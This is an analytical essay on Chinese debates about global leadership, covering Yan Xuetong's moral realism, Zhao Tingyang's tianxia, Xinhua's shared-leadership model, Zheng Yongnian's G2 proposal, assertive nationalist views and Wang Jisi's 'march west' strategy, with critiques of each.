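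In Yan's view, a humane authority punishes states that break the rules, and he admires Roosevelt's United States because its armies freed countries that Germany and Japan had occupied. According to Kallio, Yan considers hierarchy among states necessary and thinks that great powers should keep international norms more strictly than others. For nuclear weapons, this would mean that as long as the weapons do not spread, the states that have them should reduce their arsenals and guarantee the security of states without them.

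Humane authority also requires strength. In an earlier formula from his 2011 book, which Kallio reproduces, Yan scores hard power (military and economic) and soft power (political and cultural) from 1 to 3 each and multiplies the two. A tyranny has 3 for hard power and 1 for soft power, so it scores 3. A hegemony scores between 4 and 6. A humane authority always has 3 for soft power, so its total ranges from 3 to 9 depending on its hard power. A humane authority with the least hard power therefore scores the same as a tyranny and lower than any hegemony. The scores follow from Yan's definitions and don't measure anything, but they show that he does not expect virtue to succeed without military and economic power.

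### What Yan wants China to do

In a 2011 newspaper article republished by Almendron, Yan said he belonged to the minority who wanted China to take on more responsibility abroad, while the mainstream suspected a Western trap. He thought policy was already moving in his direction, because China had just voted for United Nations sanctions on the Libyan government and sent a warship and military aircraft to evacuate Chinese citizens.

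Yan (2016) gave more specific advice in a *New York Times* interview, *Urging China to Adopt a More Assertive Foreign Policy*. He said that China should form military alliances and consider having bases in allied countries. In his view, Pakistan was China's only real ally at the time. He argued that non-alignment had been the right policy in 1982, when China was very weak, but no longer served the world's second-largest power. He also wanted to cap aid and loans at 1 per cent of China's foreign reserves, about $35 billion in 2015, and to give friendly countries military aid instead. He said that poor countries often fail to repay their loans, and that economic help cannot by itself change the nature of a relationship. He therefore doubted that the Belt and Road Initiative could do so.

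Yan's case for alliances follows from his theory. Keeping a promise to protect another state requires sacrifice, so a leader that does so shows it can be trusted and attracts more followers. He believes NATO's expansion under Clinton helped the United States contain Russia and limit China's influence, while China's refusal to protect other states reduced its credibility with its neighbours. In 2016 he said alliances would even steady China's relations with the United States, because Washington would be less tempted to contain a China that had allies. He ruled out a direct war between the two countries because both have nuclear weapons.

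Opponents of alliances fear that an ally could drag China into a war. Yan answers with Michael Beckley's study of American alliances, which found that the risk is real but manageable and that American leaders' own choices mattered more. Those findings offer China only limited reassurance, because the United States was the stronger side in its rivalries for most of that history, while a rising state is not. Yan himself accepts that a rising state risks war with the dominant state if it allies with neighbours who are that state's enemies.

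Yan wrote in 2019 that only a few Chinese scholars favoured returning to alliances, though the conference surveys by Feng, He and Li suggest he had more support than he thought.

Yan also argues that China must practise at home the principles it recommends abroad, because a humane authority leads by example. For him these principles are above all fairness, justice and civility, and in the 2016 interview he added equality, democracy and freedom. He said that the essence of democracy everywhere is that leaders accept correction from the people. But he thought freedom of speech less important than a modern version of imperial China's "remonstration officials", who could criticise the emperor to his face without punishment. He thought such officials corrected strategic mistakes more efficiently. People sometimes call Yan a "liberal hawk" because he favours both military alliances and political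 reform.

Yan applied the principle of fairness to North Korea, which had just tested a nuclear weapon. He saw sanctions alone as a hegemonic, Western idea. He argued that if North Korea was not entitled to nuclear weapons, it should receive security guarantees from China and the United States in return for giving them up.

### Is the argument circular?

Yan argues that political capability rises when reform goes in the right direction, and he defines reform as change for the better. If the only way to tell that the direction was right is that the country later grew stronger, the claim that good leadership makes states rise is true by definition. His treatment of the Soviet Union comes close to this, since his main evidence that its leadership had failed completely is that the state collapsed. The Russian researchers Krivokhizh and Soboleva discuss a related complaint, that the theory lacks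 clear definitions.

Part of Yan's theory can be tested, because an observer can check whether a government wants a higher standing for its country, and whether it admits mistakes, before knowing how things turn out. Yan also says that the type of leadership predicts only which strategy a rising state will prefer. Whether the strategy works depends on the dominant state's actions as well. The testable part is much narrower than the claim that leadership decides which powers rise.

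China is a difficult case for Yan's theory. If Xi's government wants to raise China's standing and learns from its mistakes, it counts as proactive and should be seeking allies. Yet Yan wrote in 2019 that no Chinese policymaker had shown any willingness to do so, which he blames on the principle of non-alignment and years of propaganda against alliances. He may well be right, but that would mean established doctrine has mattered more than the type of leadership in the very case the theory was built to explain.

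### Is the history idealised?

Yan's model of humane authority is the Western Zhou, a dynasty that fell in 771 BCE and that Confucians remembered as a golden age. He concedes that there have been few humane authorities since. His modern example, Roosevelt's United States, is doubtful because he requires a humane authority to follow the same values at home and abroad, and the country then had racial segregation and interned more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent.

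Other critics think Yan has simplified Xunzi. Kallio observes that Xunzi treated kingship and overlordship as distinct ways to lead, or as steps towards leadership, whereas Yan makes them depend on each other. *The Conception of Morality in Moral Realism* (2024), a chapter by the scholar who first suggested the name "moral realism", adds that Xunzi thought of morality as both duties and virtues, and that Yan seems unaware of the distinction.

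Yan defends his approach by saying that he uses ideal types, against which readers can compare real governments, and that the nature of relations between states has not changed. He writes that the minister Guanzi would easily understand today's struggles for power. But Yan also accepts that the modern world differs from ancient China in many ways. His historical cases illustrate his categories better than they support the claim that humane authority would work now.

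### Is morality only a tool?

Yan says his approach to morality is instrumental. He thinks a state's material capability determines its interests, and morality affects only how its leaders pursue them. He judges governments by their actions, whatever their motives, and mainly by whether they follow rules that are easy to follow, such as keeping promises to allies and paying debts. Generous foreign aid is a higher standard that he does not expect most states to meet.

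*The Conception of Morality in Moral Realism* objects that this leaves out morally important subjects such as justice and care. Yan does include care and fairness among the moral foundations that he thinks all human cultures share, and he gave justice a central place in his 2016 interview. But a state could pass the test he uses to sort his international types by keeping its word and treating all others alike, without being especially just.

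Kallio asks whether China's appeal to traditional values might disguise a pursuit of hegemony, and where a one-party state's moral appeal would come from. Yan replies to the first worry that pretence fails. Authority depends on the trust of other states, and a government that breaks its promises soon loses it. The Qin dynasty conquered every rival by force, but the order it created lasted only fourteen years. This argument gives a state a reason to behave well while it needs followers. The reason would be weaker if the state were strong enough to do without them, or if its leaders cared little about how long their order lasted.

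Yan partly agrees with his critic about the source of China's appeal. He thinks reform at home has to come first, and he does not claim that China has completed it.

### How Yan judges China now

Yan wrote in his 2019 book that humane authority then had only a slight chance of becoming the principle of international leadership. He thought China was unlikely to adopt it fully in the foreseeable future, partly because its government pursued different values at home and abroad. He placed his hopes in Chinese millennials, who grew up learning foreign languages and whom he considered more open and individualistic than their parents.

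Yan was also cautious about China's strength, and in 2017 he warned the country against overreaching. A podcast summary, ChinaFile's *Devising a New Formula for Global Leadership* (2018), reports his argument that China could not yet take over the American role and should first strengthen its position in its own region. He thought neither China nor the United States was willing or able to lead alone, so they needed some framework for leading jointly.

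Yan and Fang (2024) write in *Interstate Leadership, Moral Realism, and their Critics* that a rising state that bids for leadership provokes the dominant state and its allies to contain it, and cannot yet provide as many public goods, such as security, as the dominant state does. Meanwhile, the dominant state finds the burden of leadership harder to bear, so there may be a period when no state leads.

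Yan's latest account is a commentary that he wrote with his Tsinghua colleague Sun Xuefeng for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. In *The Desired Global Order from Beijing's Perspective*, which appeared on 24 April 2026, they describe what the Chinese leadership wants:

- a security order without military alliances
- a political order in which no universal standard decides which systems of government are legitimate
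- a return to the open world economy from which China gained so much after the Cold War

They write that China has a "strong ambition to lead global governance" because it believes its success will attract followers in the developing world. But they say it does not intend to replace the United States as global leader in the foreseeable future, given the large gap in material capabilities. It wants to reform the order the two countries share, and it rejects a G2.

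Yan and Sun are describing the government's views here, and these differ from Yan's own on two important points. Beijing opposes alliances on principle, while Yan considers them the best way for a rising state to earn trust. Beijing also denies that universal values exist and puts economic development before civil and political liberties. But Yan's theory depends on moral rules that all states accept, and in 2016 he called freedom of speech necessary for a humane authority. By Yan's standards, the leadership Beijing seeks is not yet humane.

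The reason Yan and Sun give for Beijing's modesty is also temporary, like Deng's plea of weakness in 1990. And if Yan's formula is right, China could overtake the United States in overall capability while still trailing it in material strength.

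## Which other forms of global leadership do Chinese writers propose?

Under Yan's humane authority, other states follow one strong state because they trust it. Other Chinese writers propose different forms of leadership. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang wants a world institution above all states. A think tank at Xinhua, the state news agency, wants states and international bodies to lead together. Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist in Shenzhen, wants a formal G2. A more assertive group, including Jin Canrong of Renmin University, wants China to rely less on trade alone and use its strength more.

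| Proposal | Who would lead | By what means | What would limit the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao's *tianxia* | A world government, open to any nation that qualifies | Common laws, benefits for members, punishment of states that break the peace | A small army and a right of revolution |
| Xinhua's "new model" | All states and international bodies, with major countries guiding | The United Nations, public goods, rules and shared values | The UN Charter and the formal equality of states |
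| Zheng's G2 | China and the United States | Summits and cooperation, beginning with trade | Each other's power |
| Jin's firmer China | China, in a reformed economic system | Security guarantees and joint rules on trade imbalances | Duties on countries with trade surpluses, including China |

### Zhao Tingyang's world without outsiders

Zhao (2009), in *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)*, criticizes Western political theory for building up from individuals to nations and stopping at relations between nations, which leaves no one to represent the world as a whole. He thinks the resulting "failed world" is much worse than a few "failed states", because no country can succeed in it. His remedy is *tianxia*, a term with three meanings: all the land under the sky, the hearts of all the people who live on it, and an institution that keeps order among them. Someone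 who conquered the whole earth would therefore have *tianxia* only in the first sense.

Zhao takes the idea from the early Zhou, whom Yan also admires. About 3,000 years ago the Zhou, a tribe of fewer than 70,000 people, overthrew the Shang, who numbered more than a million. They then had to lead about 1,000 tribes, some potentially stronger than they were. They could not do this by force, so in Zhao's account they designed a system the others would want to join. The Asian Review of Books' review of Zhao's *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance* compares this to a problem in game theory in which each state had to gain more by joining than by staying outside, and all had to depend on one another.

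The system had a central government and many sub-states. The centre made universal laws, settled disputes between them and managed shared resources such as rivers and minerals. It also decided which sub-states were legitimate and led punitive expeditions against those that broke the law. The sub-states ran their own economies and kept their own customs, and people could move freely between them.

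The centre had six divisions of troops, while a large sub-state had three, a medium-sized sub-state had two and a small sub-state had one. The centre could therefore defeat any single sub-state, but two large ones together had as many troops as it did, and three had more. If the centre abused its position, it also lost its legitimacy, and its subjects could then justly overthrow it.

In *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept ‘All-under-Heaven’* (Zhao 2006), Zhao would let whoever best knows how to make all peoples happier lead a modern all-under-heaven system, but he rules out a dictator or a superpower. He does not say that China should lead it, and he points out that Mongols and Manchus once governed China under the same doctrine. The world government would set an example for others to copy and would not try to convert them. Zhao contrasts this with the American "empire", which he says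 both plays the game and writes its rules. He thinks the United Nations is not a substitute, because nations use it to bargain over their own interests and it cannot stop a superpower.

He explains less convincingly how anyone would know whether a candidate qualifies. He distrusts elections because he thinks money and the media spoil them. According to the theory he describes, most people do not know what is best for them and the elite do, so the elite should sincerely decide on their behalf, after observing social trends and seeing whom people choose to follow. This weakens the right of revolution, because the people who run the world government might well be the ones who judge whether it has lost public support.

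The history is a problem for Zhao too. He concedes that the Zhou order declined because its centre was too weak to restrain ambitious sub-states, and that it ended with the Qin conquest. Because the centre had only a small army, it did not threaten the members but could not protect them from each other. Zhao calls this a "paradoxical problem of institutional design" and wants to renew the concept, not copy it. But the problem would be harder to solve today, because a government able to discipline both China and the United States would need more force than either has.

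The best-known objection comes from the political scientist William Callahan. In *Chinese visions of world order* (2008), he asked whether *tianxia* would move the world beyond hegemony or create a new hegemony, and concluded that it would update imperial China's hierarchy for the 21st century. *Whither Chinese IR* also cites Hun Joon Kim, who argues that the "voluntary submission" of old China's neighbours looks like a myth from their perspective, and that they submitted because China was so much stronger.

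Some Chinese scholars share these worries. According to The China Story's *Tianxia 天下*, some warn of a new hierarchy with China at its centre, and others think Zhao misunderstands the Zhou dynasty. Even some of his supporters call the idea beautiful but utopian, with no practical way to achieve it.

Xu (2013), in *Is Zhao's Tianxia System Misunderstood?*, replies that many critics have misread Zhao. This is true of those who accuse him of openly reserving the top position for China. But Callahan's objection still holds, because a centre that decides which governments are legitimate is hierarchical whoever runs it. Zhao's 2005 book on *tianxia* also clearly shows his interest in China's power. According to openDemocracy's *China's grand strategy in post-western world*, he took up Beijing's policy of sending companies abroad and argued that Chinese culture should "go global" as well.

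The Party has little reason to want Zhao's institution, which could judge the Party's own right to govern, but it can still use his criticism of the present order. China Books Review's *All Under Heaven* (2025) suggests that much of *tianxia*'s appeal to the Chinese state is that it makes the American-led order look selfish and badly designed.

### Xinhua's leadership without a single leader

Xinhua News Agency's *Jointly Building a New Model of Global Leadership* (2025) proposes keeping sovereign states and sharing leadership among them. Fu Hua, the agency's president, headed the team that wrote it, so it is closer to the official view than any professor's article, though it lacks the authority of a government policy paper.

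Fu's team defines global leadership as a joint effort by states and by international, regional and non-governmental organisations, acting "on an equal footing", to solve problems that cross borders and to reform the international order. The definition excludes a big power that "dictates terms to the world". But it gives major countries a leading role, and it distinguishes those who guide global governance from those who collaborate and those who merely participate, which is a mild ranking.

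The team lists four core elements of leadership:

- the capacity to guide cooperation among many countries, by setting agendas and finding common interests
- the capacity to provide international public goods, meaning resources, services and rules that all countries share
- the capacity to shape rules and institutions that other countries accept voluntarily
- the appeal of one's values and ideas (here the team cites Yan Xuetong)

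The team thinks major countries supply most of the public goods because they have the resources. Ideally, each country would contribute in proportion to what it gains, an arrangement economists call a Lindahl equilibrium. The team does not explain how to get countries to reveal what they gain, which is the usual difficulty with this idea.

The team thinks the world now suffers from a "global leadership deficit", and blames the United States first. It accuses Washington of fighting wars from Korea to Syria, keeping about 800 bases overseas, and then "abandoning the world it created" by leaving international organisations and starting tariff wars. In the team's partly Marxist account, finance overtook industry in the American economy, manufacturing jobs disappeared, inequality grew, and Donald Trump's "America First" movement drew on the resulting anger. Meanwhile, emerging and developing countries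 came to produce more than the developed ones, but reforms to their voting power in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank stalled.

Fu's team presents all this as a refutation of hegemonic stability theory. The American economic historian Charles Kindleberger had concluded from the Great Depression that the world economy needs exactly one stabiliser. But the team describes a world that grew more turbulent when its strongest country stopped providing public goods, which is what Kindleberger would have expected. The American example shows that depending on one country is risky, but not that many countries together can do the job, and the team's own complaint about governments that have turned inward gives some reason to doubt that they can.

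The team says the new leadership cannot come from "any single country, bloc, or international organization", but it still gives China a large role. In its account, China supplies "visionary guidance", "institutional reform" and "pragmatic actions", which it shortens to VIP. As evidence of the last two, the team cites the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, more than 50,000 Chinese peacekeepers, and an international mediation body that China and 32 other countries founded in Hong Kong in May 2025. It also cites the senior UN official in China on the need for Chinese leadership.

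The guidance comes almost entirely from Xi. The team proposes that the world take its values from his 2015 list of "common values of humanity". The plan of action is his four Global Initiatives, on development, security, civilisation and governance, and the final goal is his "community with a shared future for humanity". If other countries adopted this programme, China would lead in all four of the team's senses without calling itself the leader.

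The UN Charter, the equality of states and the rule against interfering in other countries' affairs would limit China. These principles would forbid it to give orders, but they would not give other countries a way to correct China if it guided them badly. China would also keep its Security Council veto unless the Charter were amended, and it could veto any amendment.

### Zheng Yongnian's case for a G2

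Zheng Yongnian doubts that leadership can be so widely shared. He is dean of the school of public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the South China Morning Post describes him as a high-profile adviser to Beijing. *Formal China-US G2 framework key to world peace* (Orange Wang, 2026) reports that Zheng told a forum in Shenzhen on 11 July 2026 that a G2 of China and the United States already existed in fact, and that an "institutionalised" version could offer a "structural guarantee" of peace. He also suggested that each of the two concentrate its development work in regions where it has a comparative advantage. Countries in those regions might see this as a sphere of influence.

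Zheng (2026) gave his reasons more fully in *中美稳则天下稳，“两超”结构有潜力为世界提供稳定性* ("When China and the United States are stable, the world is stable"), an essay published on 22 September, the day before Xi began a state visit to the United States. He treats international order as a public good that large countries have to provide while smaller ones free-ride, and he thinks this will never change. Smaller countries can form alliances, but only of regional importance. He has little faith in the American allies who now talk of banding together as middle powers, because Europeans have discussed "strategic autonomy" for years and have become more dependent on Washington since the war in Ukraine began. In his view, a world order needs both China and the United States because only they have the economic, military and technological weight to support it.

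Zheng is less enthusiastic about multipolarity, a world with several centres of power, than most Chinese scholars. He calls it an ideal that has never existed and describes the present reality as "feudalisation". Unlike Zhao, who treats the Zhou dynasty as a model of order, Zheng uses it to warn about what happens when the centre fails. He compares the United States to the later Zhou kings, who kept their title but could no longer control the lords beneath them. Regional powers, he says, are now building their own orders and preparing to fight for supremacy.

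In the September essay Zheng made the same argument about the weight of China and the United States, but no longer asked for a formal group. He wrote that they were two superpowers, but not a "group of two" in the way that the G7 is a group of seven rich democracies. He may have been clarifying his July proposal, or bringing it closer to the official line before the summit.

Beijing had already rejected a G2. In March, an NBC reporter asked Foreign Minister Wang Yi whether China would accept one, and he denied that major countries can run the world. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2026) gives his full answer, which never uses the term "G2". Wang also said that there are more than 190 countries and that history "has always been written by many countries together". China wants an "equal and orderly" multipolar world, in which every country has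 a place whatever its size and follows the UN Charter. Caixin Global's *China's Top Diplomat Rejects G2 World Order Ahead of Trump's Planned Visit* (2026) describes the answer as a rejection.

*The U.S. and China running the world together?*, a news report on the same answer, adds two motives that Wang did not give. Much of China's diplomacy in the developing world consists of opposing big powers that dictate to small ones, and China would find it difficult to continue this as a member of a G2. China is also reluctant to accept responsibilities that could draw it into conflicts in the Middle East and elsewhere. This second motive resembles Deng's argument about losing the initiative, and it would apply even if no developing country objected.

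Beijing's rejection of the term "G2" does not settle whether a G2 exists. Singapore's ambassador-at-large, Chan Heng Chee, said in July that one was taking shape and that the world already saw China as half of it, even if Beijing was unwilling, according to CNA's *分析：中美G2形成中 建設性戰略穩定關係可能難延續* (2026). Xi's September visit ended with a joint pledge to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In The Straits Times' *Can a G-2 order work in a multilateral world?* (2026), Kishore Mahbubani and Li Li want China and the United States to go further and coordinate on global problems, as leaders rather than "co-hegemons". Wang Yi's objections would still apply if the two countries settled matters privately and then announced the result.

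Zheng admits that the relationship he considers the basis of world order is also the hardest to stabilise. He therefore proposes that the two countries first expand trade, which he says reached $550 billion the previous year despite low political trust. Their leaders would then build trust through summits, and only afterwards take up security disputes such as Taiwan and the South China Sea. Wang Jisi and the American scholar David Lampton argue, in an article summarised in Sinocism's *Chinese Debates on a Fragmenting Global Order* (2026), that Taiwan should come first because it is the most dangerous issue, and that the two sides could ease tension there more readily than people assume. Zheng's sequence is easier to begin, but it leaves the most likely cause of war until last, and a crisis over Taiwan could undo the earlier steps.

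Within a G2, the main check on each country would be the other. Zheng says China must also "manage" its own rise by balancing its trade, considering how its production and consumption affect others, and not inflaming Americans' resentment of their country's relative decline. He writes that a great power has truly risen only when people in other countries sincerely applaud. This is sensible advice to Beijing, but it gives those people no say. Yan's 2018 call for joint leadership was less urgent. ChinaFile records his view that both countries should first deal with economic growth and technology at home.

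### The assertive voices

*Unhappy China*, a 2009 bestseller by five nationalist writers including Song Xiaojun and Wang Xiaodong, comes closer to a demand for dominance. They wrote after protesters had disrupted the Olympic torch relay in Western cities. They wanted China to do business with a sword in its hand, using military power to protect its economic interests. They also wanted it to manage a larger share of the world's resources and punish the world's wrongdoers, whom China alone would identify, with no check on its judgement. The book was a popular polemic, and its large readership does not show that officials or scholars accepted its programme.

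Jin Canrong's demands in early 2026 were more limited and more practical. In January, American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, which had close economic ties with China. Most Chinese commentators reacted cautiously. According to Sinocism's *China’s Policy and Intellectual Debates* (2026), Jin was also restrained at first, but then warned that China needed to offer small and middle powers credible security guarantees as well as economic benefits, or it would struggle to compete with the United States for influence among them.

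Many others agreed that China should take on more responsibility, but they were vague about what that meant. Jin asked for a specific and demanding commitment, because a guarantee is credible only if China is prepared to fight for the country that receives it. His position is close to Yan's case for alliances and conflicts with official policy. In March, Wang Yi described even the partnership with Russia as one of "non-alliance".

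In a discussion on 28 January, Jin, his Renmin colleague Di Dongsheng and Ding Yifan of a government research centre proposed a system of "common finance", in which countries with trade surpluses and countries with deficits would share the burden of correcting imbalances. They argued that the world was becoming a "World - 1", with the United States dropping out. They said China could not simply take over the American role, or it would repeat America's structural mistakes.

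The proposal would restrain China more than almost any other country, since China has the world's largest trade surplus. The three scholars accept that the complaint that China is "walking its own road yet leaving no road for others" is legitimate. But when John Maynard Keynes proposed penalties on surplus countries in the 1940s, the United States, then the main surplus country, rejected them, and Beijing would have the same reason to refuse.

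On Taiwan, Jin is much less accommodating. On 9 February he said that China should resolve the issue before Japan finishes modernising its armed forces. It is unclear from the summary of his remarks whether he meant by force, but that deadline leaves limited time for persuasion. Zhang Weiwei, another hawkish scholar, suggested that Trump's preoccupation with the Americas gave China an opening to "act decisively" on Taiwan if a good moment came. The retired scholar Xiao Gongqin called that a dangerous misreading of the situation.

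Other assertive proposals concern China's interests farther away. Chen Wenling, chief economist at a Beijing think tank, wants four economic "red lines" as clear as the one over Taiwan. They would protect Chinese investments abroad, trade with partners such as Iran and Russia, the supply chains that Chinese firms have built overseas, and access to international straits. Tian Feilong wants China to keep up an "escalatory" posture towards Panama, which cancelled a Hong Kong company's canal contract.

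None of these writers asks China to govern the world. Taking Taiwan against the will of its people would be domination, but of a territory that Beijing claims as its own, and Chen's red lines are meant to protect Chinese interests. But China now has interests almost everywhere. If it guaranteed its partners' security and kept distant straits open, it would need forces on several continents, and other countries might struggle to tell this apart from the hegemony that Beijing promises never to seek. Jin, Ding and Di are themselves unsure that China is ready, because they think its psychological preparation for leadership lags behind its material strength.

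## Why did Wang Jisi propose that China turn west?

Jin Canrong and Chen Wenling think about China's interests across the whole world, but in 2012 Wang Jisi was worried about East Asia. China had concentrated its diplomacy there and kept running into the United States, and he thought that pushing harder would make matters worse. He therefore proposed that China "march west", towards Central Asia, South Asia and the Middle East.

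### The article of October 2012

Wang's article appeared in *Global Times* in October 2012, during a dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands (Diaoyu in Chinese) and a month before Xi became Party leader. Barack Obama's administration was carrying out its "pivot" to Asia by strengthening American alliances there and promoting the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that left China out.

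In *"Marching West," the Rebalance of China's Geo-Strategy*, Wang (2012) wanted China to counterbalance the US pivot to Asia without confronting it directly. The analyst Yun Sun explained his reasoning in a February 2013 article that the Stimson Center has republished. China and the United States were both trying to expand their influence in East Asia, and each could increasingly gain only at the other's expense. If this continued, a military confrontation might become inevitable.

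Wang thought China would face fewer obstacles to its west. The region had no American-dominated order and no established scheme of economic integration, and he did not expect the United States to form a military alliance there like the ones it had in Europe and East Asia. American troops had left Iraq and were preparing to leave Afghanistan.

He also expected economic gains. By his figures, China's trade with South Asia and Western Asia had grown more than thirtyfold between 2001 and 2011, compared with sevenfold for the rest of the world. This comparison overstates the region's importance, because trade there started from a low base, and China's three largest trading partners were still the United States, Japan and South Korea, as Wang himself pointed out the next year. He was also thinking of China's own western regions, which had 71 per cent of the country's territory but less than 19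 per cent of its output. A "New Silk Road" of trade and transport links would bring them energy and customers, and more prosperous neighbours might make Xinjiang and Tibet easier to keep stable.

Wang thought that marching west would also improve relations with Washington. Both countries wanted a stable Afghanistan, less terrorism, no further spread of nuclear weapons and a steady flow of oil. He added that the United States was "desperate for China's assistance in stabilizing Afghanistan and Pakistan", which would give Beijing leverage. Beijing would have that leverage only if it might withhold its help, so the cooperation was partly a bargaining position. That position was temporary, because the last American troops left Afghanistan in August 2021.

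Wang himself warned that the region was unstable, that other powers had rivalries there, and that local people might come to believe China was there to take their resources. He recommended long-term planning, careful diplomatic balance and more Chinese expertise on the countries concerned. He ended by saying that he was not proposing a "clear-cut foreign policy", and he did not want China to abandon East Asia. Yun Sun's *March West*, a companion piece from Brookings, describes the idea as China's own rebalancing, with land power and sea power developing side by side.

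### From the west to "the middle"

A year before the article, Wang was still arguing that China should keep a low profile. Rolland (2024), in *Mapping China's Strategic Space*, a study of how Chinese strategists imagine their country's sphere of interest, quotes him complaining in 2011 of "empty arrogance" in some Chinese people's dealings with foreigners. He feared that China would lose opportunities and damage its relations with the West if it took a higher profile.

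By 2013 Wang was taking a much broader geographical view. He argued in *North, South, East, and West — China is in the "Middle"* that China did not belong wholly to any of the four and could connect them all. It was an Asian country whose territory reached far into the continent, and a developing country that was pulling ahead of other developing countries. He counted China, Europe and the United States as the three great centres of political and economic power, each bordering one or two oceans and backed by a large land mass. He thought Russia, India and Japan had more trouble deciding where they belonged.

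Wang rejected one argument against marching west, though he called it seemingly rational. It held that if the Middle East was going to stay chaotic, China could leave it to the Americans and Europeans, and that the worse things became, the harder Washington would find it to move its forces to the Pacific. Wang replied that disorder spreads and that China had already lost a great deal of money in the Libyan war of 2011. He wanted Beijing to have more of a say on Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and Syria, issues on which it had mostly restated its principles.

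*China in the Middle* (Wang 2015), a shorter version published in an American magazine, kept the westward turn in the formula "stabilize the East, march to the West", but made it the core of a "Pan-Peripheral Strategy" that covered all of China's surroundings. Wang wanted land routes from China's eastern ports to the Indian Ocean, the Mediterranean and the Atlantic. He also wanted supply bases for warships and cargo ships around the Indian Ocean, from the Bay of Bengal to the Gulf, the Red Sea and Africa, but not permanent military bases. He wanted China to prepare in case it had to take or approve "forceful actions" to protect its interests or its citizens.

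In 2012 Wang was looking for a way around a dangerous situation in one region, but by 2015 his plan covered nearly every region of Eurasia and its surrounding seas. This breadth weakened it as a strategy, because a strategy is partly a decision about what to neglect, and it is hard to find anything in the 2015 essay that China should neglect. He had also become less hopeful about the Americans. He had once expected them to need China's help in the west, but now he wrote that they had "deep-laid designs" to control the politics and resources of Eurasia. He still advised China to draw closer to them, and to Japan, Russia and India.

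Rolland calls the 2015 essay a "greatly expunged" version of the earlier one, which suggests that Wang hid his ambitions from American readers. The English text of the 2013 essay supports this only in part. Wang dropped the goal of becoming a global power "responsible for the whole world" and the idea that the whole world was China's periphery. But he also dropped a sentence that would have reassured Americans, which said that China should not pursue "Asian hegemony". He kept the naval bases and the use of force, though Americans would not have found these reassuring.

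### The case for the sea

China has a long land border and a long coast, and Chinese strategists call such a country a "composite land-sea power". In 2000 Shao Yongling, an army colonel, and Shi Yinhong of Renmin University examined how earlier examples, such as France, Spain and the Netherlands, had fared. As Rolland recounts, they concluded that such countries can be attacked by both land and sea, and that expanding in both directions at once takes luck and great diplomatic skill. They therefore argued that China should concentrate its efforts, and that if it wanted to expand at sea, it first had to secure its land frontiers through good relations with Russia and Central Asia. They also suggested a new Silk Road.

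Rear Admiral Yang Yi agreed with Wang even less. According to Brookings, he argued that China could not become a global great power without expanding into the Pacific and Indian Oceans, and that the west was at most a "strategic backyard" to keep quiet. Official policy was moving toward Yang's position, and a few weeks after Wang's article appeared, the Party's congress endorsed the goal of making China a strong maritime power.

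Among civilians, Zhang Wenmu, a professor at Beihang University in Beijing, has argued at length for sea power. His book *China's Maritime Rights* is one of four popular works in which the British scholar Christopher Hughes saw Chinese nationalism turning to geopolitics, including talk of "vital space" and secure access to resources. Zhang developed his geopolitical views in a 2017 journal essay. An admiring Asia Times column summarised the essay in 2019.

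Zhang starts from the western Pacific, which he connects directly to China's national interests. He would treat the Yellow Sea, the East China Sea and the South China Sea as parts of one "Western Pacific Chinese Sea", with Taiwan as the key. If China held Taiwan, its line of control would move east of the island, its nuclear submarines could strike back after an attack, and its exports could leave port safely. He thinks geography favours China in this contest and partly makes up for its weaker technology, because the United States has to spend heavily to cross an ocean and maintain a chain of island bases, while China can fire medium- and long-range missiles from its own land.

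He extends the same reasoning to the Indian Ocean by way of the Tibetan plateau, but it is much less convincing there. Missiles on the plateau may reach far out to sea, but the plateau cannot serve as a port, and the Himalayas and India separate it from the ocean.

Zhang is cautious about Central Asia. He claims that the middle latitudes of Eurasia have only ever had room for two and a half strategic powers among Europe, Central Asia and China, so one of the three is always fragmented. This formula is unconvincing as history, but his examples are better. The British Empire, tsarist Russia and the Soviet Union all pushed into Afghanistan or Central Asia, and none had lasting success. Zhang concludes that China must recognise the limits of its own power there. An apparent Italian translation of his essay, in Limes' *Non tutte le Cine sono di Xi*, opens by denying that geopolitics is the study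 of how a country can expand.

Both men believe that China's power has limits, but they disagree about where China should use it. Zhang thinks China's trade and nuclear deterrent will remain exposed until it controls the waters off its coast, however many railways it builds across Asia. Wang thinks that trying to control those waters is the most likely way to start a war with the United States. His forecast has held up well. The Star's *Beyond bipolar* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he was still describing a structural confrontation between the two countries, an American policy of containment and mounting tension over Taiwan. His proposal to turn west is harder to judge, because China expanded westward and at sea at the same time.

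Jiang Peng, another scholar in Rolland's survey, had warned against that in 2016. In the twenty years before the First World War, he writes, Kaiser Wilhelm II received proposals for a powerful navy, a railway from Berlin to Baghdad and German supremacy in Europe, and eventually agreed to all of them. His neighbours then allied against Germany. Jiang thinks China should imitate Bismarck, define itself as a regional land power and avoid alarming the United States at sea. Wu Zhengyu, a specialist on sea power, explains that good intentions would not be enough, because neighbours and the leading naval power judge a country like China by the size of its fleet, even if it built the fleet for defence. Jiang's views are closer to Wang's than to Zhang's, but his warning also applies to Wang's 2015 essay, which proposes railways to the Atlantic and supply bases around the Indian Ocean.

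### Would the west be any easier?

Wang responded to worries about instability by arguing that the risks to China's west differed from those in East Asia, where the danger came from disputes between states. He thought instability in Central Asia, South Asia and the Middle East came mainly from poverty, religious and ethnic conflict, and terrorism within countries, and that major powers were unlikely to fight each other there. This offers some reassurance to a government that fears war with the United States, but less to a company with a mine or railway in a country that collapses. Wang himself gave Libya as an example.

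Russia is a more delicate problem because it ruled Central Asia until 1991 and still treats the region as its sphere of influence. Chinese roads, loans and security agreements there are bound to weaken Russia's position, yet nearly every version of the westward strategy assumes that Russia will be friendly. Rolland argues that China could not have expanded at sea without a secure rear, so a quarrel with Moscow would damage the maritime strategy too. So far Russia has tolerated China's advance, perhaps partly because it is in no position to resist. Two Chinese scholars, Wang Jinguo and Xie Yushi, argue in Sinocism's *American Decline, Chinese Exposure* (2026) that the war in Ukraine has turned Russia's population decline into a "demographic earthquake" and is reducing Russia to a narrower, Eurasian power.

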